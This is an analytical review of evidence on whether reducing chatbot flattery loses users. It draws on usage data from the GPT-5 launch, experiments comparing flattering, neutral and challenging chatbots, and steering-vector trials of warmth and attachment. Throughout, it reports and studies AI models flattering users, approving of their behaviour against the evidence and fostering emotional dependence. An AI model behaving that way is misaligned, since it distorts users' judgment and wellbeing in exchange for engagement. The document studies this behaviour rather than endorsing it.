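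The same phone data showed fewer Americans abandoning the app than before. People seem to have used ChatGPT less but not given it up. The share who also used Perplexity, an AI search tool, had doubled since July but was still small. Someone who missed GPT-4o's affectionate replies would be unlikely to look for them in a search tool.

GPT-4o's character seems to have attracted people. Staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, the Journal reported. But when the data company Surge AI had evaluators compare it with GPT-5, 48% preferred GPT-4o, 43% preferred GPT-5 and 9% were undecided. That five-point lead is modest, given that OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-4o to be nearly three times as flattering.

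Too much else changed in these months to attribute either the growth or the slowdown to flattery.

| When | What else changed | Likely effect on use of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 made fewer errors and was better at coding | Up, hiding any loss from the cut |
| August 2025 | Faulty switch between models; older models removed | Down, for reasons unrelated to flattery |
| August 2025 | Warmer GPT-5; GPT-4o restored for paying users | Up, by undoing part of the change |
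| Autumn 2025 | Google's new image generator, then Gemini 3 | Down |
| Autumn 2025 | Reminders to take breaks, parental controls, more careful replies to people in distress | Down, especially in long sessions |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the last of these changes, an update on 3 October, reduced poor responses to distressed users by 65 to 80%. People who used ChatGPT for emotional support would have noticed both this change and the fall in flattery, and may not have told them apart. Google's gains are a less complete explanation for the fall in time spent in ChatGPT, which began before Gemini's sharpest rise.

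According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the AI app market was slipping by early 2026, and one in five AI app users had more than one such app. These users can compare a cooler chatbot with a warmer one every day. But when Altman explained in August 2026 why OpenAI had fallen behind, he blamed its product direction and pretraining research (eWeek, *OpenAI's Reset*, 2026), neither of which is obviously about tone.

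On balance, the second reading fits the evidence better. Few people seem to have left ChatGPT because of the cut, and even among paying users, the group that held on to GPT-4o was probably small. The cut may well have reduced the time people spent with ChatGPT, and may have slowed growth by a few per cent. That would be enough to alarm a company with a goal of 5% more daily users.

### Data that would settle the question

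OpenAI probably already has much of the answer. It compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in A/B tests before the launch, but the only result it published from them was the fall in flattery. In its account of the April episode, OpenAI said that such tests also track usage patterns. If it released the share of each group that came back after a week and after a month, outsiders could see how many users the switch drove away.

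That comparison would still mix the effect of reducing flattery with the effects of everything else new in GPT-5. A better test would randomly give some users GPT-5 and others a version trained the same way but with a weaker penalty on flattery. If 60% of users normally return after three months, OpenAI would need about 38,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of its users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point. It would have to run the test for months, because the April test had shown that people like flattery at first.

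The events of August 2025 also created a rough natural experiment, because paying users got GPT-4o back within days and free users did not. If losing GPT-4o drove people away, free users who had relied on it for personal conversations should have reduced their use more than similar paying users did. The two groups differ in other ways, so researchers would need to compare each group's use with its own earlier use.

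Neither test would show where the missing users went. A company such as Apptopia could check by tracking individual phones whose owners used ChatGPT heavily before August and much less afterwards. This would separate people who defected to a more flattering rival from those who opened no chatbot in its place, whose lost time no competitor gained.

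## Experiments that let people choose between chatbots

Much else changed along with flattery in the GPT-5 launch, so the effect of flattery is hard to isolate. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving people chatbots that differ mainly in how much they flatter. In three studies of personal advice, people preferred a flattering chatbot to one that disagreed with them or stayed neutral. In a fourth study, mostly about economic decisions, people slightly disliked a chatbot that flattered more than usual. These results are consistent if today's chatbots already flatter about as much as people like.

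### Approval and disapproval after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested their eleven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a single reply, which either approved of their actions or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel they had had and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering chatbot in this experiment approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

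The table shows how people's answers differed after flattering replies, compared with disapproving ones, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
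| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People reacted less strongly when the quarrel was their own, but the flattering chatbot still made them 13% more willing to use it again. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the chatbot, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

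The 13% probably overstates what a developer would lose by reducing flattery, because Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one that told people they were wrong, and had no neutral version. They found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Although this is a drawback in an experiment, it is encouraging for developers because a chatbot that stopped approving of everything might still leave many users feeling supported.

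Developers may not be able to keep users happy by adding warmth as they cut flattery. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, half the replies used warm, human-like language and half used machine-like language. The tone made no significant difference to how highly people rated the reply or how willing they were to come back. This was a weak test of warmth, though, because each person read only one reply about somebody else's quarrel.

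Users may like a chatbot for its flattery without realising it. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants rated the flattering and disapproving chatbots as equally objective, and that some described the flattering one as fair or honest. A user who leaves for a more flattering rival may therefore believe that the rival gives better advice, and the developer may not win that user back by advertising its own chatbot as more honest.

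If a developer trained its chatbot to argue with users, they could trust it less as well as like it less. In a set of experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

### Three styles side by side

Participants in the quarrel experiments each saw only one kind of reply. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people compare chatbots in the last of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In that study, 500 Americans each described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned the user's reasoning. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o.

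Participants then chose the chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference. The reported test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the neutral and challenging chatbots, but it doesn't show which of the two more people chose.

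These figures give a rough estimate of what a developer acting alone could lose. Suppose two developers each have half the market, one makes its chatbot neutral, and everyone then chooses again as freely as these participants did. The flattering developer would get at least 54.6% of users. The neutral one would keep the 20 or 25% who liked neutrality best, plus anyone who wanted a challenge but preferred neutrality to flattery. Its share would fall from 50% to somewhere between 20% and 45%, so it would lose between about a tenth and three-fifths of its users. The smaller loss is half of what Lucozade lost in volume.

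Even the better of these outcomes may be too pessimistic, because the neutral chatbot was unusually cold. GPT-4o flatters even when not told to, so the researchers used a second AI step to remove validating or affirming language from the neutral replies. That step may have removed ordinary sympathy along with the flattery, and a developer could keep the sympathy.

People's reasons for their choice suggest that this sympathy matters. Those who picked the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say that it was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

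In an earlier study in the same series, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot. The flattering one scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for understanding and care, and 0.73 higher for recognising the person's strengths. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary.) The two chatbots scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A less flattering chatbot can evidently be just as informative, but users may leave it because they feel less understood.

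When Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 228 people what kinds of support mattered to them, they cared much less about emotional support and validation from an AI than from someone close to them. Yet most people who tried all three chatbots chose the one that offered the most validation. A developer that relied on surveys could therefore underestimate how many users it would lose by reducing flattery.

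### How the usual chatbot compares

Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, also compared a validating chatbot with a challenging one, but added a popular model with no special instructions. According to Lee's Korean blog article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each discussed a romantic or relationship problem with one of the three chatbots.

People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in greater depth. People liked the ordinary chatbot and enjoyed talking to it about as much as the validating one, and they explained their thinking in about the same depth with both.

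If people wanted much more validation than today's chatbots give them, the validating chatbot should have been clearly more popular than the ordinary one. But its instructions may have had little effect, because the ordinary model was already so agreeable. Lee gives the direction of the results but not their size, and with about 146 people per chatbot, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

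Participants reported feeling that they had learned more from the challenging chatbot, which could be a selling point, but the experiment did not test whether they made better decisions about their relationships. Lee also points out that each person had a single conversation, so a chatbot that challenges people might earn their trust over months of use.

### More flattery in economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann instead made a chatbot more flattering than usual. In March 2026 they recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in stocks, how much money to share with a stranger, or how much tax somebody owed. Real money depended on many of these decisions.

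Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own or after talking for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary version had instructions that imitated products such as ChatGPT, and its flattery was close to the market average in a comparison with 102 other models. The more flattering version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering one.

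After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants. Those who had asked for the same chatbot got it again in a later conversation, and those who had asked for a different one got a different model with different instructions. Nobody knew in advance whose choices would count, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly. Economists call such choices incentivised.

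| | Effect of extra flattery | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who chose the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

On average, 65% of participants asked for the same chatbot again, so a fall of 1.5 points is tiny. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to no change. The results rule out a large gain from extra flattery in this setting. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model had almost four times as large an effect, which suggests that a developer could offset a small loss from its choice of tone by improving the model.

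Participants had little incentive to choose carefully, though. Each had a 1 in 100 chance of affecting one short conversation, and some may have asked for a different chatbot out of curiosity.

### Why ordinary advice brought people closer together

The experiment mainly tested whether flattering advice pushes people further towards what they already wanted to do. For example, one group of people might lean towards sharing a lot of $3 with a stranger, and another towards sharing very little. A chatbot that tells each group it is right might be expected to widen the gap between them.

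Without a chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations across the decisions. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen it. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

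The likely explanation is that the ordinary chatbot gave people useful information despite its slant. People made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer after talking to it, and the gap narrowed more in conversations that contained more facts. They may also have learned to discount its praise. Suppose an honest assessment of a plan would be 5 out of 10 and the chatbot's flattery adds 2. A user who expects this hears a 7, subtracts 2 and arrives at 5. If the developer raises the flattery to 4, the user hears a 9, still subtracts 2 and arrives at 7, which is too high.

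The same reasoning applies when developers cut flattery. If the chatbot suddenly stops inflating its ratings, a user who hears a 5 still subtracts 2 and concludes that the plan deserves a 3. A fair reply then sounds like criticism until the user's expectations adjust. Cutting flattery in small steps would keep this error small, and telling users about the change might too. Nobody has tested this with a cut in flattery, but it is a reason for gradual change that holds whether or not people's tastes adapt.

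The finding also affects how much a developer gains from cutting flattery, which the game between two developers set at 1. Ordinary chatbots helped people on the whole in these decisions, so the harm may be smaller than critics assume. But Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could do more damage when people's identities or conflicts are involved. The quarrel experiments suggest that it does, although they compared flattering advice with disapproving advice rather than with no advice.

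Developers may be able to reduce much of the harm without removing what people enjoy. In the experiments described by PsyPost, people's views became more extreme mainly because the chatbot presented one-sided facts, but people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the balance of arguments was a better predictor than agreement of how far people's choices moved together, and that flattering language was the weakest predictor. A developer could begin by adding the missing counterarguments and tone down the encouragement later.

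### A bliss point near today's level

The studies differ in two ways that could explain why people liked flattery in some and not in the other. The first is what people asked about. Someone upset about a partner may want support, while someone working out a tax bill wants the right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for a chatbot's help more often on questions with a correct answer than on moral ones.

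The other difference is the direction of the change. Cheng and colleagues compared the usual amount of flattery with far less, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more. Hall and Hart's results suggest that direction matters. Their participants discussed relationships, so if only the subject mattered, they should have preferred the more validating chatbot, but they liked it about as much as the ordinary one.

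A simple curve shows how both results can be true. Let $x$ be the percentage of a chatbot's arguments that support the user, and let $b$ be the bliss point on that scale. Demand, the percentage of people who would choose the same chatbot again, might then follow

$$D(x) = D_{\max} - k(x-b)^2$$

where $k$ sets how fast demand falls on either side of the peak. Suppose that the bliss point is exactly at today's level of 62. Conlon and Schwardmann's increase to 77 lowered demand by 1.5 points, so $k \times 15^2 = 1.5$ and $k$ is about 0.0067. A chatbot that mostly argued against the user, with 20% supporting arguments, would then lose $0.0067 \times 42^2$, or almost 12 points. The same curve thus produces a small loss from extra flattery and a large one from a chatbot that usually disagrees.

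On this curve, a balanced chatbot, with 50% supporting arguments, would lose only about 1 point. But the experiment does not show where the peak is, so it does not establish that such a cut is safe. Curves with other peaks fit the loss of 1.5 points equally well but give very different predictions for a cut.

| Assumed bliss point | Change in demand if supporting arguments rise from 62% to 77% | Change if they fall from 62% to 60% | Change if they fall from 62% to 50% |
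|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | −1.5 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 62% | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 66% | −1.5 | −0.3 | −3.4 |
| 68% | −1.5 | −0.9 | −9.6 |

If people would like a little more flattery than they get now, an increase to 77% overshoots their favourite level and makes the chatbot somewhat less appealing, but a cut moves away from that level and can reduce its appeal much more. Even a small first cut would then make the chatbot less appealing. Conlon and Schwardmann tested only an increase, so a developer cannot use their experiment to work out which of these rows it is in.

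Hall and Hart's results hint that people seeking relationship advice may prefer slightly more flattery than chatbots give today. If people really did like the validating and ordinary chatbots equally, and preference rises and falls symmetrically as flattery increases, the level people like most would be midway between the two. Alternatively, flattery may barely affect preference in that range, or the two chatbots may have been almost the same. Still, a developer that wants to start where the risk is lowest would do better to begin with factual and financial questions than with relationship advice.

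It could not avoid personal conversations for long, because so many people have them. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month, about 44% of whom had used it for mental health or psychological counselling. Some of those conversations concern serious decisions, where unwarranted approval could do particular harm.

The curve describes an average, and individual preferences vary. 45% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred one of the less flattering chatbots. A developer that cuts flattery may therefore also attract some users from its rivals, so its net loss could be smaller than the number who leave.

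### Payment, saved history and time

None of the four studies measured whether people would leave a chatbot they already used, and no participant had to cancel a subscription or give up months of saved chats. Participants in the quarrel and relationship experiments only said whether they would come back. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants picked a favourite among three unfamiliar chatbots, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made a choice that might affect a few minutes of conversation.

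These switching costs should make people less likely to leave than the experiments imply. For example, someone might value a more flattering chatbot at an extra $2 a month but be willing to pay $50 to avoid rebuilding their history with a new one. Switching would be worthwhile only if they expected to use the new chatbot for more than two years. In an experiment that removes the $50 switching cost, this person would appear likely to leave, although they may never do so.

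The protection is weaker for people who have no history to lose. New users choosing a first chatbot are in much the same position as a participant comparing A, B and C, and so are people who already use several chatbots. They can ask one for help with a spreadsheet and talk about a painful break-up with another that is more sympathetic. The developer of the first would keep the account but lose those conversations, which would not show up in a count of users.

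The experiments were also short. People who enjoy praise for ten minutes may find it grating after a month, or they may come to depend on it. Ibrahim and colleagues followed other participants for three weeks, which is a better test of whether tastes change. The labels A, B and C carried no reputation, whereas real users choose between brands they have read about and may trust or distrust for other reasons.

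In May, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered a trial, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, that would answer part of the question about payment. They planned to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions and rate AI answers that agreed or disagreed with their own. The researchers would use the ratings to determine what kind of AI each participant could get, and would ask how much the participant would pay for access.

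Their design also tests whether people like answers that agree with them because they think those answers are accurate or because they enjoy the agreement itself. Some participants would learn the correct answer before rating the AI's reply, and others only afterwards. If people stop favouring agreement once they know it is wrong, they wanted to be right and mistook agreement for accuracy. A developer could then keep many of them by showing why its chatbot's corrections are true. If they still prefer a wrong answer that agrees with them, better explanations will not be enough. The trial would measure how much people value agreement when a chatbot answers quiz questions, but not what it would take for them to abandon one that holds years of their conversations.

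## Trials of whether users get used to a less warm chatbot

A user's first reaction to a less warm chatbot may not last. People on low-salt diets came to prefer less salty food, although eating fewer sweet foods did not change how much sweetness people liked. Researchers have since followed chatbot users for several weeks. In the largest trial, people found the less warm versions of a chatbot more engaging as time passed, but those with warmer versions grew more attached to theirs. In a separate trial that varied flattery itself, the appeal of flattery showed little sign of fading.

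### A dial for friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) recruited 2,028 British adults in spring 2025 to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to what they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot acts as a friend. It jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, talks about itself and takes an interest in the user's life. Half of the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half debated British policy.

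The researchers made the five versions with a steering vector, which works like a dial. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own numbers as it writes:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's list of numbers at one stage of its processing, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the setting of the dial. If a number in the list is 0.8 and the matching number in the vector is 0.2, a setting of +1 changes it to 1.0, a setting of −1 changes it to 0.6, and a setting of 0 keeps it at 0.8. To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The five versions had settings of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5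 and +1.

A written instruction to be friendly or formal would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants with a cold version could therefore hardly make it warmer by asking.

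### How enjoyment changed over four weeks

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Ratings peaked at +0.5, a moderately friendly setting. The friendliest version scored lower, perhaps because people find it uncomfortable when a machine claims to have lived a life. In a separate test with 297 people, the friendlier replies were about as coherent as the others, so incoherence does not explain the lower score.

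The typical model released in 2025 would be at about +0.3 on this scale. People may therefore like slightly more friendliness than they usually get, in which case even a small cut would make a developer's model less appealing. But the trial had no settings between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1, so the level people like most could be some way above or below +0.5.

In the first session, people with the two warm versions (+0.5 and +1) found their chatbot 11 points more engaging than people with the two cool ones (−0.5 and −1) found theirs. By the twentieth session the lead was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, which is habituation, while ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19. There are 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, so these slopes should have closed the gap by

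$$19 \times (0.17 + 0.19) = 6.84$$

points, leaving a lead of about 4.2. The two slopes thus account for the whole fall.

Slightly more than half of the change came from people coming to like the less warm versions more. If a developer made its chatbot less warm, the chatbot would therefore become more appealing over time, even if users never tired of a warmer rival.

At the same rate, the remaining lead would have disappeared after another 12 sessions, or a little over two weeks. The lead may well have lasted longer, because the researchers fitted straight lines to the ratings, which would hide any levelling off.

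Users rated the warm versions no more helpful on average than the cool ones, and the difference in ratings did not change significantly over the month. People seem to have tired of the friendly manner without changing their minds about how useful the chatbot was. Emotional conversations also began 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but over the whole month they had no significant advantage.

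A developer that tests a new personality for only a day or two would overestimate the lasting value of warmth. In this trial, the warmer chatbot's lead in the first session was almost three times its lead at the end. Preference training that relies on people's choices between single answers has the same weakness.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

People do not always pursue what they enjoy most. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the urge to get more of it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a theory in which repeated drug use can make some people's brains more responsive to the drug, so that they want it more without liking it more. A milder example would be someone who keeps checking a phone app that has become boring.

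The difference between wanting a chatbot and enjoying it matters for whether users leave for a rival, because a user who wants a chatbot may keep returning to it after the pleasure has faded. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this with the warm versions.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Average lead of the warm versions | Change in that lead over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 | Shrank |
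| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Grew |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Participants might have become careless in their ratings, but that would shrink any difference between versions, so it would not explain why the difference in sadness grew. But sadness rose among users of every version, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose their chatbot. Some of it may have been ordinary sadness at finishing something.

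The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took longer but earned no extra pay. Of the participants, 44% said goodbye, with odds about twice as high as among people who had talked to the chatbot only once. People with the moderately warm version said goodbye most often, but so many people with the coldest version also did that the warm and cool groups did not differ significantly overall. This is weaker evidence for an effect of warmth than the questionnaires provide.

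The split between liking and wanting was clearer in some participants. Over the month, 23% came to like their chatbot less but feel sadder when the week's conversations ended. The researchers estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cool one would add one person to this group. It would take only 11 people if the conversations were also emotional rather than political.

These figures count any rise or fall in a person's ratings, however slight, so some people probably landed in the group by chance. A single question about sadness is also a weak measure of wanting. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots, which concluded that the studies did not show true attachment or addiction. Stronger evidence would be people returning, unpaid, to a chatbot they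 no longer enjoyed.

Users' satisfaction with a developer's cooler chatbot could catch up with satisfaction with a warmer rival, even as the rival's users became harder to win back. The wish for AI companionship also seems to depend on which chatbots people have been using, which strengthens the case for developers to reduce warmth together. But one conversation had no significant effect on that wish a month later, so trying a warmer rival once is unlikely to be enough to draw a user in.

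### Three weeks of flattery

Flattery differs from relationship-seeking, and Ibrahim and colleagues varied it more directly. In the fourth of their five studies, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. The three chatbots had the same instructions about tone and style and differed only in how they responded to people's views. Participants had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

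People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral one. This feeling grew with both chatbots over the three weeks, but faster with the flattering one. Other ratings, such as mood after the conversation, stayed level or fell slightly, but ratings of helpfulness and mood remained higher for the flattering chatbot.

If people tired of flattery as quickly as they tired of relationship-seeking in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the 11-point lead would have shrunk by about 4 points by the twelfth session. Three weeks should therefore have been long enough to see some decline. This trial had smaller groups and used different questions, so it could have missed a modest decline, but it does not support the idea that users soon get bored with flattery.

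The two trials' results differ even on how understood users felt. In the first, this feeling declined over time, and it declined faster with the warm versions. One possible reason for the difference is that simulated friendship becomes repetitive, while flattery can stay fresh because it responds to whatever the user has just said. A chatbot's stories about its own life, for example, may charm people in the first week but seem false by the fourth. But the trials also used different models and topics, and half of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were debating policy, where feeling understood may matter less.

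Participants with the neutral and challenging chatbots were not significantly more likely to drop out than those with the flattering one. Overall, 15.7% of the people assigned to a chatbot did not finish. Kirk and colleagues also found no difference in dropout between their versions. This suggests that few people dislike a less agreeable chatbot enough to quit, but participants in both trials were paid, so they had much more reason to stay than a customer who can open a free rival. Ibrahim and colleagues paid about $12 an hour, plus $10 for completing all 12 sessions.

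At the end, participants who used the flattering chatbot were still more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to the chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and persisted. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with others. Users may therefore become attached to a flattering rival quickly, and a developer could wait a long time for the novelty to wear off.

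A smaller but longer trial adds little evidence. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared an empathetic chatbot with a less empathetic one as exercise coaches for six weeks. The less empathetic coach still received good average ratings, but users trusted the empathetic one more. Eighteen people dropped out, perhaps because the chatbot repeated itself.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

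People became more interested in emotional support from a chatbot after using it every day in a 28-day trial that researchers ran with OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported the trial, and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later used it to study whom people want to talk to.

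The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both. Overall, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

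| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI at the start | Would choose AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The increase did not occur among people who discussed non-personal topics, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone can't explain it. Of the conversation features Shi and colleagues examined, how often ChatGPT validated people's feelings had the strongest association with the increase. A rise of one standard deviation in validation was associated with almost double the odds of choosing AI at the end, after adjusting for people's initial choice.

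The researchers did not vary validation, so it may not have caused the shift. People who open up more receive more validation, and their habit of sharing problems predicted the choice almost as well as validation did. Validating a feeling is also different from approving of a decision.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers analysed 981. They excluded many who missed daily tasks or surveys or used the chatbot too little, so the sample probably leaves out people who got bored with ChatGPT after a week. Participants also only said what they would do, and the alternative was a human rather than a rival chatbot. With those limits, the trial supports the earlier suggestion that a developer should start cutting flattery in factual conversations, where users seem to develop less of a taste for emotional support.

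### How far the results apply to a cut in flattery

The dial Kirk and colleagues used to adjust the model's friendliness also changed how much it flattered users. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a wider range than the trial used. If the score rose roughly evenly across that range, the warm versions in the trial scored about 26 percentage points higher than the cool ones. People who grew to like the cool versions were therefore probably also getting less flattery.

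But it is impossible to tell which change the participants got used to. They may have come to appreciate a chatbot that did not pretend to have feelings and hardly noticed that it agreed with them less. In the policy debates, the chatbot argued for a fixed position, so it had little chance to flatter people who held the opposite view. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is better evidence about flattery, and its results are more discouraging.

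Participants in both trials kept the version they started with, so neither trial tested a switch from a warm or flattering version to a cooler one. Losing a familiar version may be harder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two abrupt changes. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, the share of negative posts on a ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, the share on its forum rose from 13% to 38%. People who post on these forums are unusually keen users, and the analysis covers only the first 30 days after each change, so the anger may have faded later.

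*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) hints that users might get used to a less warm chatbot. It gave people who already had AI companions an unfamiliar chatbot and compared their engagement with the two. The gap was 0.28 points at first, rose to 0.70 in the second week, then fell to 0.58 and back to 0.28. Only the two middle gaps were statistically significant. Disappointment with a replacement may therefore peak after a week or two and then ease. But the chatbot was new to participants, rather than a less warm version of a companion they had lost.

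Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues offered participants a rival chatbot. Their results can show whether people find a less warm chatbot more pleasant over time, but not whether they would have kept using it long enough for that to happen if they could have switched to a rival.

### The trial that is missing

Researchers already have the tools to test directly whether users adapt to less flattery. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes a steering vector for flattery. A trial could use one to reduce flattery for people who had got used to it, without changing the chatbot's tone or abilities.

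For the first month, everyone would use a chatbot with the usual amount of flattery. The researchers would then randomly divide them into three groups. One would keep the usual level, another would have it halved all at once, and the third would reach the same lower level in ten weekly steps. The trial would continue for at least three months after the last step, since preferences for salt took about that long to settle. Half of each group would also have a button that opened a second chatbot, identical except that it still flattered users at the usual level. The researchers would pay people for answering surveys, whether or not they used either chatbot.

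Once a month, participants would compare several levels of flattery in a blind test to show whether their preferred level had changed. If it fell along with the product's level, use of the second chatbot should decline over time. If it did not change, people whose chatbot became less flattering in small steps should eventually press the button about as often as those who had the sudden cut, but it would take them longer to reach that rate.

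The button would also test the case for developers acting together. If the favourite level fell among people without a second chatbot but not among those who had one, access to a flattering rival would be preventing adaptation, as a salt shaker may keep people from getting used to less salty food. A developer acting alone could not then rely on its users' tastes to change, however slowly it reduced flattery.

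Such a trial would need to be large, but not impossibly large. Suppose 20% of people in one group and 25% in another regularly used the second chatbot. The researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Three groups, each split in two, would require about 6,600 people, plus extra to allow for dropout. Kirk and colleagues recruited about a third of that number.

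An academic team would have to use an open model, because steering requires access to a model's internal activity. Its participants could return to the more capable chatbots they used before. A developer could run the trial on its own product, where users could lose saved conversations by leaving. It could not easily add a rival's chatbot to its app, but it could let users switch to its previous version instead, as OpenAI did when it brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

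## What competing developers have done

If flattery won users, we would expect developers to have added more of it as competition grew. One large survey of models found that flattery has stayed level since 2024, while another found that chatbots acted increasingly like friends from 2023 to 2025. Developers' own records include both increases and cuts in flattery, but not how many users a cut gained or lost.

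### Two surveys of about a hundred models

Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots of September 2026. The messages covered the 30 decisions in their experiment. The user leaned one way in half the messages and the other way in the rest. Another model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply.

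Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A few of the earliest models were less one-sided, but since 2024 the share of supporting arguments has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.766). Scores for flattering language and for agreement showed no significant trend either.

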